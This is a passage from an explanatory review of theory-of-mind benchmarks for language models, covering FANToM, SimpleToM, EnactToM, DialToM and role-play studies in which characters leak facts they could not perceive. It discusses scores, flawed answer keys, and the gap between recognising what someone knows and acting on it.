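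The human score is also less reliable than it looks. Eleven computer science students answered 32 sets of questions, with one student per set, so 87.5% means they got 28 sets right. Kim and colleagues didn't ask the students the yes-or-no questions because they considered those questions redundant for people who had already made the lists. A student therefore had to get three answers right per set, while a model had to get eleven or more.

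### The 2026 rerun

In 2026, Lukas Frei ran part of the benchmark on newer models and posted the results on an online forum. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% on "All", and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. GPT-5.5's score is a large improvement on 12.3%, but still about 20 points below the students' score. The 67.4% and 12.3% scores are not strictly comparable, for several reasons.

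To save time and money, Frei used 174 of the benchmark's 870 question sets, which leaves a margin of error of about seven points either way. He also replaced the original text-matching grader with a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano. Text matching can fail an answer that names Kailey only to explain that she was away, so some of the gain may come from fairer marking.

Easier questions may also have raised Frei's figure. Frei's sample kept the benchmark's proportions of facts that someone had missed and facts that everyone had heard, and the figure may combine the two. Kim and colleagues score them separately in the benchmark's online repository, where GPT-4o gets 2.0% on the main task and 45.5% on a control task in which nobody has missed anything. The easier questions cannot account for all of Frei's figure, because no mixture of the two scores could exceed 45.5%.

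Newer models may also have seen the questions in training, because the benchmark has been public since 2023. Such exposure can raise scores considerably. When Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Flan-T5-XL, on some of the conversations and tested it on others about different topics, its "All" score rose from 0.1% to 53.7%.

The starting point of 12.3% is rather low because GPT-4 answered without reasoning first. When Kim and colleagues told it to think step by step, it scored 26.6%, which is a fairer comparison with models that reason by default. Later results vary widely. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) used 64 of the conversations and a similar all-correct score. GPT-4o scored 11.1%, or 40.7% with step-by-step reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1 scored 37.9%. But OpenAI's o3-mini, also trained to reason, never scored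 above 1.9%, however much reasoning it did.

de Haan and colleagues interpret reasoning models' gains on FANToM as they do the gains on their own stories, as greater reliability rather than a new kind of theory of mind. On this benchmark the distinction matters less than it might elsewhere. Kim and colleagues called GPT-4's successes illusory precisely because they were inconsistent, so a model that becomes consistent has answered much of the criticism.

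A stricter test on the same material suggests that recent models still often lose track of what one person has heard. *ABACUS* (Wang and Zang, 2026) selects one person in each of 100 conversations and pairs a fact that person knew with a fact they had missed. As with the true-belief controls, always answering "no" gets no credit. Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model from late 2026, reasoning at maximum effort, answered 73% of the single information-access questions correctly, but got both questions right for only 50% of the pairs. It did better on beliefs, with 84.5% of single questions and 70% of pairs correct. It answered all six questions about a person correctly in 35% of the conversations. These percentages measure something different from GPT-5.5's "All" score.

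### Crediting people with too much or too little

Frei describes two opposite kinds of error. In one conversation, Josue talks about volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador and how it changed his priorities. Nathaniel joins only afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 still counted Nathaniel as knowing about it because Josue had told the group. It treated the group as a single listener and overlooked when Nathaniel had joined.

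The other error is to demand explicit proof that someone knows something. In Frei's example, Tatianna tells the others how she has used her own difficulties to help people. Jada replies, in front of Cash, that this is turning a challenge into an opportunity. GPT-5.5 was too cautious in judging what Cash had learned from the exchange, as though he would have had to say it himself.

Wang and Zang found a similar case with Kimi K3. Josiah misses the start of a discussion about how overcoming bias takes continual self-improvement. After joining, he describes overcoming his own biases, and Emma repeats in his presence that people need to keep learning. Kimi K3 answered no when asked whether Josiah knows that the conversation emphasised ongoing self-improvement. It weighted his absence at the start heavily and treated the later remarks as insufficient.

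The balance between these errors seems to have changed. In 2023, when models listed who had heard the information, they more often included someone who had missed it than left out someone who had heard it. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the first error but, for most models, increased the second. Frei found that the newer models had a fairly persistent tendency to leave people out. This matches o3-mini's bias towards false beliefs on the stories about moved objects.

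The first error would lead a speaker to say too little and the second to say too much, as with missed false and true beliefs in the stories. Suppose Gina asks an assistant that has followed the whole discussion to help her choose a present to keep Anna training. If the assistant assumes that Gina heard Anna's remark about her goals, it has no reason to mention the remark, and Gina will go on believing that Anna relies on music. An assistant that made the second error with Josiah would explain to him a point he had just heard Emma make.

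The "All" score penalises both errors equally, although only the first is likely to leave a listener with a false belief. If models spoke the way they answer these questions, the newer ones would tend to over-explain. A better FANToM score therefore doesn't necessarily mean fewer misled listeners, because some of the improvement could come from models recognising more often what people know.

### Doubtful answers

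Some of the models' answers that were scored as wrong may be correct. In one of Frei's examples, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there. Elena leaves, and later Nina comes in and says that she is back. Collin greets her as Elena. The question is whether Collin believes Nina knows about the tradition. According to the answer key, he believes she doesn't, because Nina was not there when he explained it. The model Frei tested answered that he believes she does, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. The model's answer is at least as good as the official one and takes more account of Collin's point of view.

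The way Kim and colleagues generated the conversations may explain the confusion. To introduce a character, they told the model writing the conversation that the character "comes back after leaving the conversation", so even a newcomer might announce a return. Similarly, in a sample item in their paper, Alec says "I'm back!" although he has not spoken in the excerpt. According to the answer key, he doesn't know which funds Hazel invests in, but a reader could reasonably suppose that he had been there earlier and heard about them.

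Frei suggests that benchmarks should also grade the reasoning behind an answer, which would separate a model that confuses two people from one that notices that Collin has confused them. It is unclear how many items have such flaws. Wang and Zang excluded only one item, which they already knew was inconsistent, and Kimi K3 still failed half of the information-access pairs. The students also faced any flaws in their 32 sets. Doubtful items probably prevent any careful reader from getting a perfect score, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between models and people.

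### An onlooker with the full transcript

As in the false-belief stories, the model in FANToM observes the conversation without taking part. It has the full transcript of the relevant part, including every arrival and departure. The people in the conversation have no shared history, and the answer key counts everyone present as having heard and understood every remark, although real listeners forget and misunderstand things.

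Because the model has the full transcript, it also never has to seek out information about what someone knows. *AURA* (2026) describes a method for agents to look for missing information before answering. On 400 FANToM questions, the extra searching took time and brought no benefit, because everything relevant was already in the model's context. A coding agent usually has no comparable record of what its user has read, been told by colleagues or remembers from last week, and FANToM doesn't test whether a model notices that such evidence is missing.

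## SimpleToM: recognising that someone is unaware but not using it

FANToM's questions are all about who knows what, but a speaker also has to use the answer. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models do this by asking three questions about the same character, one about what the character knows and two about things that depend on that knowledge.

### Mary and the mouldy chips

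In one of the stories, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions about this, each with two options:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- Will Mary pay for the chips or report the mould? (She will pay.)
- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes, because she had no way of knowing.)

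The first question tests explicit theory of mind, and the other two test applied theory of mind. All three depend on the fact that nobody can see through a Pringles can. The story doesn't state this and avoids words such as "sees" and "notices", so a model can't rely on those words to find the answer.

SimpleToM has 1,147 of these two-sentence stories. Their settings include second-hand goods with hidden defects, locked phones and misconduct that nobody witnessed. Language models wrote 3,600 drafts, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three annotators all accepted on every point. They then tested 21 models, including these seven:

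| Model | Is the person aware? | What will the person do? | Was that reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Guessing would give 50% on each question, so a score of 10% means the model repeatedly makes the same mistake. The wrong options for the last two questions fit a character who knows about the mould. Llama 3.1 405B almost always recognised that the character was unaware, but nine times out of ten it judged the character's behaviour as if the character had known. People who answered the questions for 50 of the stories were much more consistent.

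The last four models in the table reason before they answer. Two of them scored highest, but GPT-5 was no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at predicting behaviour. Setting o1 to reason harder raised its behaviour score by only 1.4 percentage points. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) also found that reasoning models did not consistently beat their non-reasoning counterparts on other theory-of-mind tests.

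The high scores on the first question are less impressive than they look, because SimpleToM has no true-belief controls and a model that always answers "no" would get 100%. Gu and colleagues left out informed characters because a model could answer correctly about them from the facts alone.

### Reminding the models of their own answers

To see what would help, Gu and colleagues put each model's own answer about awareness into the prompt before asking about behaviour or judgment. In other runs, they told the models to think step by step, or to think carefully about what each person is aware of. Each cell below gives the behaviour score, then the judgment score.

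| Help given | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% / 15.3% | 58.2% / 10.0% | 67.0% / 24.9% |
| Reminder of own answer | 82.8% / 42.2% | 89.5% / 25.8% | 96.9% / 84.1% |
| "Think step by step" | 62.8% / 39.2% | 57.2% / 35.2% | 77.2% / 39.4% |
| Think about who is aware of what | 87.4% / 86.7% | 87.5% / 79.9% | 92.7% / 77.8% |
| Reminder, and think about who is aware | 93.5% / 94.7% | 94.9% / 90.7% | 96.9% / 96.5% |

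Telling the model to think helped much less than telling it to think about awareness. One of GPT-4o's answers suggests why. In the story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the toolbox contained a dangerous snake, that the neighbour would be concerned mainly about safety, and that the neighbour would therefore keep away and call animal control. It never considered whether the neighbour knew about the snake. When the prompt told it to think about awareness, it recognised that the neighbour did not know.

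### The explicit-to-applied gap

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, express the difference between the two kinds of question as a single number:

gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

In the SimpleToM experiments, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 99.4% of the awareness questions, 28.9% of the behaviour questions and 26.2% of the judgment questions. There are as many behaviour questions as judgment questions, so the model's applied accuracy is the average of those two scores, about 27.5%, which is 71.9 percentage points below its awareness accuracy. Its average over all three kinds of question is 51.5%, which looks like guessing and hides the near-perfect awareness score and the very poor behaviour and judgment scores.

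The gap between a model's explicit and applied scores means little without the scores themselves, because a gap near zero can mean either that the model uses nearly everything it recognises or that it recognises very little. With both kinds of help, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averages 96.7% on SimpleToM's applied questions, only 1.2 points below its awareness score. OpenAI's small open model GPT-oss-20B has a gap of −0.8 points on OpenToM, a set of stories about characters who move each other's belongings, but it scores only 35.1% on the explicit questions and 35.9% on the applied ones.

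A gap between explicit and applied scores also means less when the two kinds of question are about different things. In one OpenToM story, Diego moves a scarf that Amir likes from a basket to a donation bin. The explicit question is how Amir feels about this, and the applied question is whether, from Amir's perspective, the basket is now less full. A model could fail either one for reasons unrelated to the other. SimpleToM's questions about Mary give a cleaner comparison because they all depend on the same fact that Mary doesn't know.

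### Missing ability or unused ability

Saxena and colleagues tested two explanations of the gap. A model might lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to its consequences, or it might be capable of that reasoning but not use it unless something in the prompt brings it out. They measured how much of the lost accuracy three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters could recover on four benchmarks when given help. The help included reminders, instructions to write down who knew what, and similar questions with answers. In some runs, they also briefly trained the model on those answered questions and reset it before the next test question.

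Reminding Llama 3.1 8B of its own answer closed much of the gap on SimpleToM, raising its behaviour score from 28.9% to 63.2%. Adding the brief training raised the score to 69.7%. Showing the model an answered behaviour question without any training worked about as well (66.0%), but it lowered the judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%, so the model had not learned to use awareness in general.

The other benchmarks gave mixed results. Answered examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's applied score on OpenToM from 38.0% to 66.5%. DynToM follows a person's changing beliefs and feelings through five scenes. Even when given a table of the correct mental states for every scene, the three models scored only 42.2%, 22.0% and 14.5% overall, where guessing would give about 14%. Hi-ToM, which tests beliefs about other people's beliefs, has no separate explicit questions, so it can't measure the gap between explicit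 and applied scores, but help also raised all three models' scores on it.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that models can do better than their unaided scores suggest, and that a real lack of ability may explain some of the remaining errors. Their SimpleToM results may overstate the recovery because the right action in every story is that of someone who doesn't know. An answered example could therefore teach a model to pick that kind of action without considering what the character knows. The judgment scores are also fragile. Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.0% in this study and 23.4% in the original one. One team scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the options, and the other used the text the model wrote.

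The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also lists the possibility that a model represents a belief but the representation is not connected to how the model chooses its actions. Testing this requires a task in which the model itself has to act.

### Predicting a move and responding to it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. This distinction differs slightly from SimpleToM's distinction between explicit and applied theory of mind. Predicting that Mary will pay is applied in SimpleToM but literal in *Position*, because the model only makes a prediction.

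Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win earned one point, a tie nothing, and a loss cost one point. They measured functional theory of mind by regret, the average number of points per round that the model gave up compared with the best possible play:

regret per round = (1/T) · Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here T is the number of rounds, rₜ is what the model earned in round t, and r*ₜ is what the best response would have earned. Against an opponent that always plays rock, someone who always plays paper has a regret of 0, and someone who plays at random has an expected regret of 1.

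Meta's Llama 2 70B correctly predicted the opponent's move, rock, 96.8% of the time, but still played almost at random. Its regret was 0.97. Playing the winning reply to its own predictions would have reduced that to 0.05.

The newer Llama 3 70B did better. But even when the researchers told it the opponent's next move, its regret was 0.24, compared with 0.08 for a simple learning program that had to discover everything by trial and error. A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 played as well as that program, with a regret of 0.07, but predicted only 63.7% of the opponent's moves. These are old models and a very artificial game, but the results show that a model can be good at either prediction or play without being good at the other.

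### Zero per cent in a simulated house

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a more realistic test of much newer models. Small teams of agents work in a simulated house, where they must put objects in the right places or open the right cupboards. Each agent has private information, cannot enter certain rooms and can send only a few messages. After each run, the researchers asked the agents what their teammates knew.

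On the harder half of the 300 tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, though they answered an average of 45.0% of the belief questions correctly. Juneja and colleagues present this as a sharp gap between reporting a belief and acting on it, but the 0% score requires three successes in a row, while the 45.0% is an average over single runs. In single runs, the models completed between 3.3% and 8.3% of the tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, a model that succeeds 8.3% of the time would succeed three times in a row on only about one task in 1,750, so a score of 0% was almost inevitable. If the models also had to answer each belief question correctly three times in a row, their average would be about 16%.

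The way the researchers made the hard tasks also widened the gap. The program that generated them worked from examples, 90% of which were tasks that leading models had failed to complete. This selected for tasks that models failed to complete, not for belief questions that they answered wrongly. On the standard tasks, for which 80% of the examples were failed tasks, Gemini-Pro completed 39.2% of the tasks but answered only 27.5% of the belief questions correctly.

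The individual failures are more informative than the overall score. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 of them and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one, an agent knew which cabinet an object belonged on but told its partners only after they had put it on the wrong one. In eight, an agent did its part, such as opening a fridge, but didn't make sure that the teammate who needed to know had found out. The migration agent made a similar mistake when it did the work but left out the one fact the user needed.

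### Whether the failures lie in theory of mind

Answering applied questions takes more than theory of mind. Predicting that Mary will pay requires knowing how shoppers behave, and putting the right object on the right cabinet requires planning. A model could fail at either task while correctly understanding what everyone believes.

The reminder experiment largely answers this objection for SimpleToM's behaviour questions. The reminder consisted only of a question about awareness and the model's own answer, with no information about shoppers, yet it raised GPT-4o's score from 49.5% to 82.8%. GPT-4o must already have had the common sense needed for the additional questions it got right, but had failed to use the fact that Mary was unaware.

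The judgment questions are weaker evidence, because even with the reminder GPT-4o scored only 42.2% and Llama 3.1 405B only 25.8%. One reason may be that "reasonable" can mean sensible given the facts or sensible given what the person knew. Mary's decision to buy the mouldy chips was reasonable only in the second sense. In one answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the behaviour was unreasonable "regardless of the awareness of the specific issue", which suggests it was judging by the facts. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings, and no score rose above 30%. But their human participants mostly understood the question as intended. Whatever the cause, an assistant that judged people by facts they could not have known would treat them unfairly.

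The objection is stronger for the games and the simulated house. Llama 3 70B still made errors after the researchers told it the opponent's move, so those errors cannot be failures to predict that move. Riemer and colleagues suspect that the model has trouble reasoning over a long record of past rounds. In EnactToM, the researchers first ran each task with all the private information revealed to everyone, and discarded it if the agents still failed. This rules out tasks that were physically too hard, but it doesn't test whether agents can plan whom to tell and when, because they already have all the information. *ToMAS* (2026), a study of failures in teams of AI agents, warns that some of these failures come from the tools or communication rules and have nothing to do with what a partner knows.

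Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *DialToM*, tried to isolate the step from belief to behaviour using real conversations, mostly from counselling and emotional support. Most of the 14 models were good at inferring a speaker's beliefs, feelings and trust from the conversation. The researchers then hid the conversation, gave the models a correct description of the speaker's state of mind, and asked which of four continuations fitted it. GPT-5 fell from about 95% on the first task to about 16% on the second, below the 25% expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83% on the second task, so not all language models have this difficulty.

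Scores that far below chance suggest that models favoured the wrong options, which GPT-4o wrote to be plausible. A state of mind also doesn't determine what someone will say next. A professional counsellor got all 20 sample questions right, which shows that they could be answered, but a second expert got 80%, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. When the wrong options came from unrelated conversations, GPT-5 scored over 90% on the counselling and support dialogues. Its failures on the harder version may therefore come as much from difficulty telling similar continuations apart as from difficulty using beliefs.

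*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) examined 40 failures of a system built on GPT-4o that kept an explicit record of events. In 13, the system had misread the story or lost track of events. In the other 27, the record was correct, but the system reasoned incorrectly about beliefs or about what would have happened had events been different.

A correct answer to an applied question can also mislead, because the model may have learned a template, as with the stories about moved objects. SimpleToM's behaviour questions are the best evidence of the gap between recognising that someone is unaware and using that to predict what they will do, because models fail these questions without a reminder but succeed when shown their own answer about the person's awareness.

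### Knowing that the user does not know

If the gap carries over from stories to conversation, a model could recognise that its user is unaware of something and still write as if the user knew. In a hypothetical example from Gu and colleagues, Matt, a professional athlete, often eats at a burger restaurant whose meat contains a banned growth hormone. His AI assistant has read about the contamination. If asked directly whether Matt had heard about the hormone, the assistant might well say no. But if it still assumes that he will refuse the burger, it has no reason to warn him, and he goes on believing that the food is safe.

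SimpleToM never asks a model to write anything to Mary or Matt, so this remains a prediction. Models do make a similar mistake when they write dialogue for characters, who sometimes repeat things they could not have heard. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) suggests that leading models can act on beliefs when those beliefs are the goal. Models had to give characters particular beliefs by choosing which rooms to send them into, and the best current models could plan this. But the migration agent's goal was to change a database, and nobody told it to make sure the user knew which one it had changed.

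The gap also affects which remedies would work. A model that wrongly thinks the user knows about the test copy needs better evidence about the user, but if it would correctly answer that the user doesn't know, a reminder before it writes the report might be enough. But SimpleToM's reminder also tells the model which fact matters, because the question about awareness names the mould. An agent with hundreds of lines of log in its context would first have to work out that it should ask about the test copy's address.

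## Role-played characters who repeat what they could not hear

SimpleToM's questions each offer two options, so they don't show how a model would answer in its own words. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) studies models speaking freely as characters in games and simulations. The software behind such a character records who can hear whom and which languages each character knows. It passes this record to the language model that speaks as the character, so the model has information the character lacks.

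In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse, and a character who doesn't know Spanish overhears them. When a companion asks what they said, Google's open model Gemma-4-31B, speaking as the character, answers that they were talking about a mirror in the warehouse. People make similar mistakes. *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication* describes an experiment in which speakers who had to keep a large square secret often called the other square "the small square", which gave the secret away.

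### Twin scenes and net use

A character who mentions the warehouse might simply have guessed. To measure guessing, Zhang wrote each of 480 scenes in two versions that differ only in the hidden fact, which consists of an object and a place. The score is called net use:

net use = share of replies that name their own version's fact − share that name the other version's fact

In one pair of scenes, a volunteer called Mira Sen is out of earshot when Alex speaks. Alex says in version A that the glove is in the church, and in version B that the broom is in the stairwell. Both versions mark the remark as inaudible to Mira in the record. Speaking as Mira, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B answered in version A, "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church", and in version B it named the broom and the stairwell. A reply counts as naming a fact if it mentions the object or the place. The first row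 below gives the score for these two replies, and the other rows show what different replies would have scored.

| Mira's replies in versions A and B | Name their own version's fact | Name the other version's fact | Net use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glove in the church; broom in the stairwell | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 100 points |
| "Try the church" both times | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 points |
| "I didn't hear anything" both times | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 points |

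A model whose characters never reveal anything would also score 0. Zhang therefore ran control scenes in which the character could hear or understand the same remark, and checked that the models passed it on.

### What the characters gave away

Zhang tested 11 open-weight models with up to 40 billion parameters. Net use averaged 67 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for English speech out of the character's earshot, and no model scored below 45 on either. When noise replaced the speech, only 0.3% of replies named the fact, so the models were getting the fact from the speech.

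The models leaked unheard speech more than foreign speech, and the gap between 67 and 72 understates the difference. The record marked unheard speech as inaudible, but for foreign speech it only listed the languages the character knew. When the record labelled both kinds directly, the models leaked unheard speech 27 points more than foreign speech. Adding a sentence saying that the character does not speak the language lowered net use of foreign speech by 33 points, but six of the models still scored between 39 and 69.

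The models also leaked actions the character couldn't see (61 points) and private messages to other people (72 points). The hidden facts affected what characters did, too. Four models had to choose between two places to search, and moving the hidden object from one to the other shifted their choices by 49 to 63 points.

Most of the models could identify what the character could perceive. In a separate call, Zhang showed each model the same scene and asked whether the character could understand the speech. Ten of the 11 models answered correctly for at least 87% of the scenes. Net use was 68 points on the scenes they got right, almost the same as on all scenes. One character stated the limit and broke it in the same reply: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though." Misreading the scene explains some of the other leaks. GLM-4.7-Flash always answered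 that the character understood the foreign speech, and Phi-4 recognised only 34% of the time that a character could not hear.

The characters' free speech shows the same gap that Gu and colleagues found between recognising that someone is unaware of something and using that knowledge. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) reports a similar gap outside role-play. Models that correctly judged whether a sentence suited its context often failed to produce a suitable one, although for GPT-4o the two abilities went together on some tasks.

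*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in simulated surveys. The researchers told GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models to answer as people who had never heard of certain obscure products and organisations. When asked directly, the simulated people never claimed to know them, but they rated real items with a good reputation 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than invented ones with similar names. Part of that difference may come from the names, since "Psyllyer humb" is an odder name for a supplement than "Psyllium husk".

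### Why the question about perception needs its own call

Asking a model what someone can perceive may change what it does next. In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave models a picture of numbered blocks on a table, with a partition hiding the largest block from a "director". The director says "move the largest block", which should mean the largest one the director can see. This is a version of the game in which Keysar's participants reached for objects the director couldn't see.

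Six GPT models chose the hidden block 12 to 88 percentage points more often when the prompt first asked which blocks the director could see, even though they mostly answered that question correctly. The written reasoning of another model, Qwen3.8-27B, suggests an explanation. After being asked about the director's view, it more often interpreted the request to move a block as referring to its own view. When the prompt stated that the director neither knew about nor referred to hidden blocks, fewer than 1% of replies correctly identified what the director could see but chose the wrong block.

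A model that answers correctly about someone's view and then acts wrongly may therefore have misunderstood the request. Zhang avoided this problem by asking about perception in a separate call. The result also makes SimpleToM's successful remedy, reminding a model of what someone doesn't know, look less dependable. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier version of the block task in which asking about the director's view raised correct moves from 12% to 59%, but the same kind of question made the models worse in their own version.

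### Leading models, size and reasoning

Five of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested rarely leaked. The table shows net use in points, including for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model. The last two columns compare short prompts with versions that add four features of the longer prompts used in the first two columns.

| Model | Unknown language | Out of earshot | Out of earshot, short prompt | Out of earshot, short prompt with borrowed features |
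|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 | 6.2 | 67.2 |

All six proprietary models relayed nearly everything the character was allowed to know, so they weren't succeeding by withholding information. They also faced the hardest version of the test, in which the companion asks what was said. When the speech was in a foreign language, the 11 smaller models scored 82 points on that question, but about 50 when the companion only asked whether the character had caught it or what to do next. The failure is therefore common in open-weight models and mostly absent from the best proprietary ones.

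Larger models do not necessarily leak less. In the Qwen3.5 family, net use for foreign speech rose from 14 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 83 at 9 billion. In the Gemma 4 family, it rose from 13 points in the smallest model to 70 at 12 billion, then fell to 46 at 31 billion. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) found a similar rise when models were given a secret word and told to write a story without hinting at it. No story contained the word, but a model whose secret was "violin" described a stringed instrument in amber wood. Another model was shown two stories at a time and asked to match secrets to them. It could not do this for stories by small Llama models, but it succeeded 84% of the time for stories by the 70-billion-parameter version. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models pay closer attention to their instructions, including the secret itself. A very small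 model may leak little because it makes little use of what it has read.

Reasoning before answering helped only some models. Claude Sonnet 5.5's net use for foreign speech fell from 26 points to 3 when Zhang raised its reasoning effort from low to high. Across seven open-weight models, reasoning made no difference on average to net use for foreign speech. It lowered average net use for unheard speech by 8.5 points, almost entirely because Qwen3.8-27B dropped from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse with reasoning. It wrote in its reasoning that two people were gossiping "in a language he doesn't understand", but its character then said where the wallet was.

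### The same scene in a different layout

Gemma-4-31B leaked speech that its character could not hear at 51 points with Zhang's longer prompts, but hardly at all with the short ones. To find out why, Zhang moved features of the longer prompts into the short ones, one at a time, keeping what the character could hear the same in every version. Changing only the layout of the scene record raised Gemma-4-31B's leakage from 0 to 62 points, and from 0 to 96 on a fresh set of scenes. Qwen3.8-27B was more sensitive to the character description, which raised its leakage from 9 to 68 points.

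Two proprietary models were also affected. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points when all four features changed together, although neither the layout nor the character description had an effect alone. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose by 8 to 15 points with any one of them. A model that passes in one format may thus fail in another, and a test with a single format can't rule this out. A working agent's context varies far more than these prompts did, since it mixes instructions, code and tool results.

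### An all-seeing narrator

Zhang suggests that the models learned this from fiction. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe things the characters didn't notice, so a model that continues a scene may write as an all-knowing narrator. To test this, Zhang asked models to write the character's line as the scene's author instead of playing the character. As authors, the models leaked 76 points of foreign speech and 81 of unheard speech, compared with 82 and 87 in role-play.

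Playing a role is therefore not the main cause. But the result doesn't show that writing fiction is, because a competent author would also keep a character from repeating what she couldn't hear. Older work makes the fiction explanation more plausible. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 and another model each write both sides of conversations between two people with private goals. It compared these with conversations between two separate copies of a model, each knowing only its own side. The characters written by a single copy achieved their goals more often. When they haggled over a price, they always reached a deal, while the separate copies often didn't.

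The companion's question may also encourage leaks. In the exchange with Mira, the user plays the companion and asks what information she got about the item and its location. The question implies that she got some, and the model has the answer. A model trained to be helpful could put answering the user ahead of staying in character. This can't fully explain the leaks, because net use was still 53 points when the companion only asked whether the character had caught the remark.

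### Showing the model only what the character perceives

The most reliable fix was to remove what the character couldn't perceive from the scene before showing it to the model. In the version *Think Twice* (2023) introduced for false-belief stories, the model first cuts the story down to what one character knows, then answers from the shortened story. *Staying In Character* (2026) builds a similar limit into the memory of role-playing systems, so they retrieve only facts the character has access to.

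In one of the two filtering methods Zhang compared, the model lists what the character can perceive and then answers from the list. This cut net use of unheard speech by about 65%, but the result depended on the list's accuracy. Some models left unheard speech off their lists and then leaked almost none of it, while six models often listed it as heard.

In the other, a program uses the game's record to replace each hidden event with what the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away". Average net use fell from 61 points to zero, and characters still passed on what they were allowed to know. Deleting hidden events also stopped the leaks, but characters mentioned the observable part only 32% of the time, compared with 100% when the events were replaced.

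The program succeeds because the model no longer has any information to withhold. The program needs a correct record of what each person can perceive, which a game has and a coding agent usually doesn't. Even with such a record, the fix wouldn't work for the migration agent, which must know things the user doesn't in order to tell the user about them. The user doesn't know about the test copy, so the filter would remove it from the agent's context and the agent couldn't mention it.

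*PerspectiveGap* (2026) tests models on a task of this kind, in which a main agent writes instructions for other agents that can't see its context. The main agents made mistakes both by passing on material that a recipient didn't need and by leaving out facts that it needed.

*PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) proposes a method that a speaker could use. The model keeps the whole story but first writes out what the character does and doesn't know, for example that Liam does not know Owen moved the radish. On false-belief questions, this beat earlier prompting methods, including the one from *Think Twice*, by an average of 7.3%. The tests used closed questions and older models, the newest being GPT-4o. Zhang's results are a reason for caution, since many models leaked even when the record plainly said the character couldn't hear.

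Filtering could still help check a draft. The agent would write its report using its full context, and a second copy of the model would read the report with only the user's messages for context and say which database had changed. If the copy wrongly answered "the live one", the agent would know to revise. But a simulated reader may not make the mistakes a person would. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) notes that researchers have so far used only simulated listeners to test systems that plan their messages around a listener's changing knowledge.

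### A test with a real reader

Zhang's characters reveal too much, whereas the migration agent says too little. Both errors could come from treating the model's own information as someone else's, but they affect the listener differently. The companion who asks about the mechanics learns where the mirror really is, and at worst wrongly concludes that the character speaks Spanish. A model could reveal nothing it shouldn't in these scenes and still write as if its user had read the log. The experiment is good evidence that information can affect what a model says even when the model recognises that the person in question lacks it, but it doesn't measure how often users form false beliefs.

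In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), three models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote a robot's requests for help, and 70 people tried to follow them in a browser game. Half of these people, the "experts", could see information such as the names of the robot's parts, and the other half, the "novices", could not. Experts succeeded 73.9% of the time and novices 57.5%.

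Requests that people had written for an earlier round show that novices need the parts described. When a request identified the parts only by made-up names such as "Vornak", 88.9% of experts succeeded but only 7.3% of novices did. When it instead described what the parts looked like, 85.7% of experts and 68.8% of novices succeeded. The speaker had to add information, whereas Zhang's characters had to withhold it. But the game measured whether people completed the task, not what they believed, and a novice who has never heard of a Vornak probably knows that they are missing a fact.

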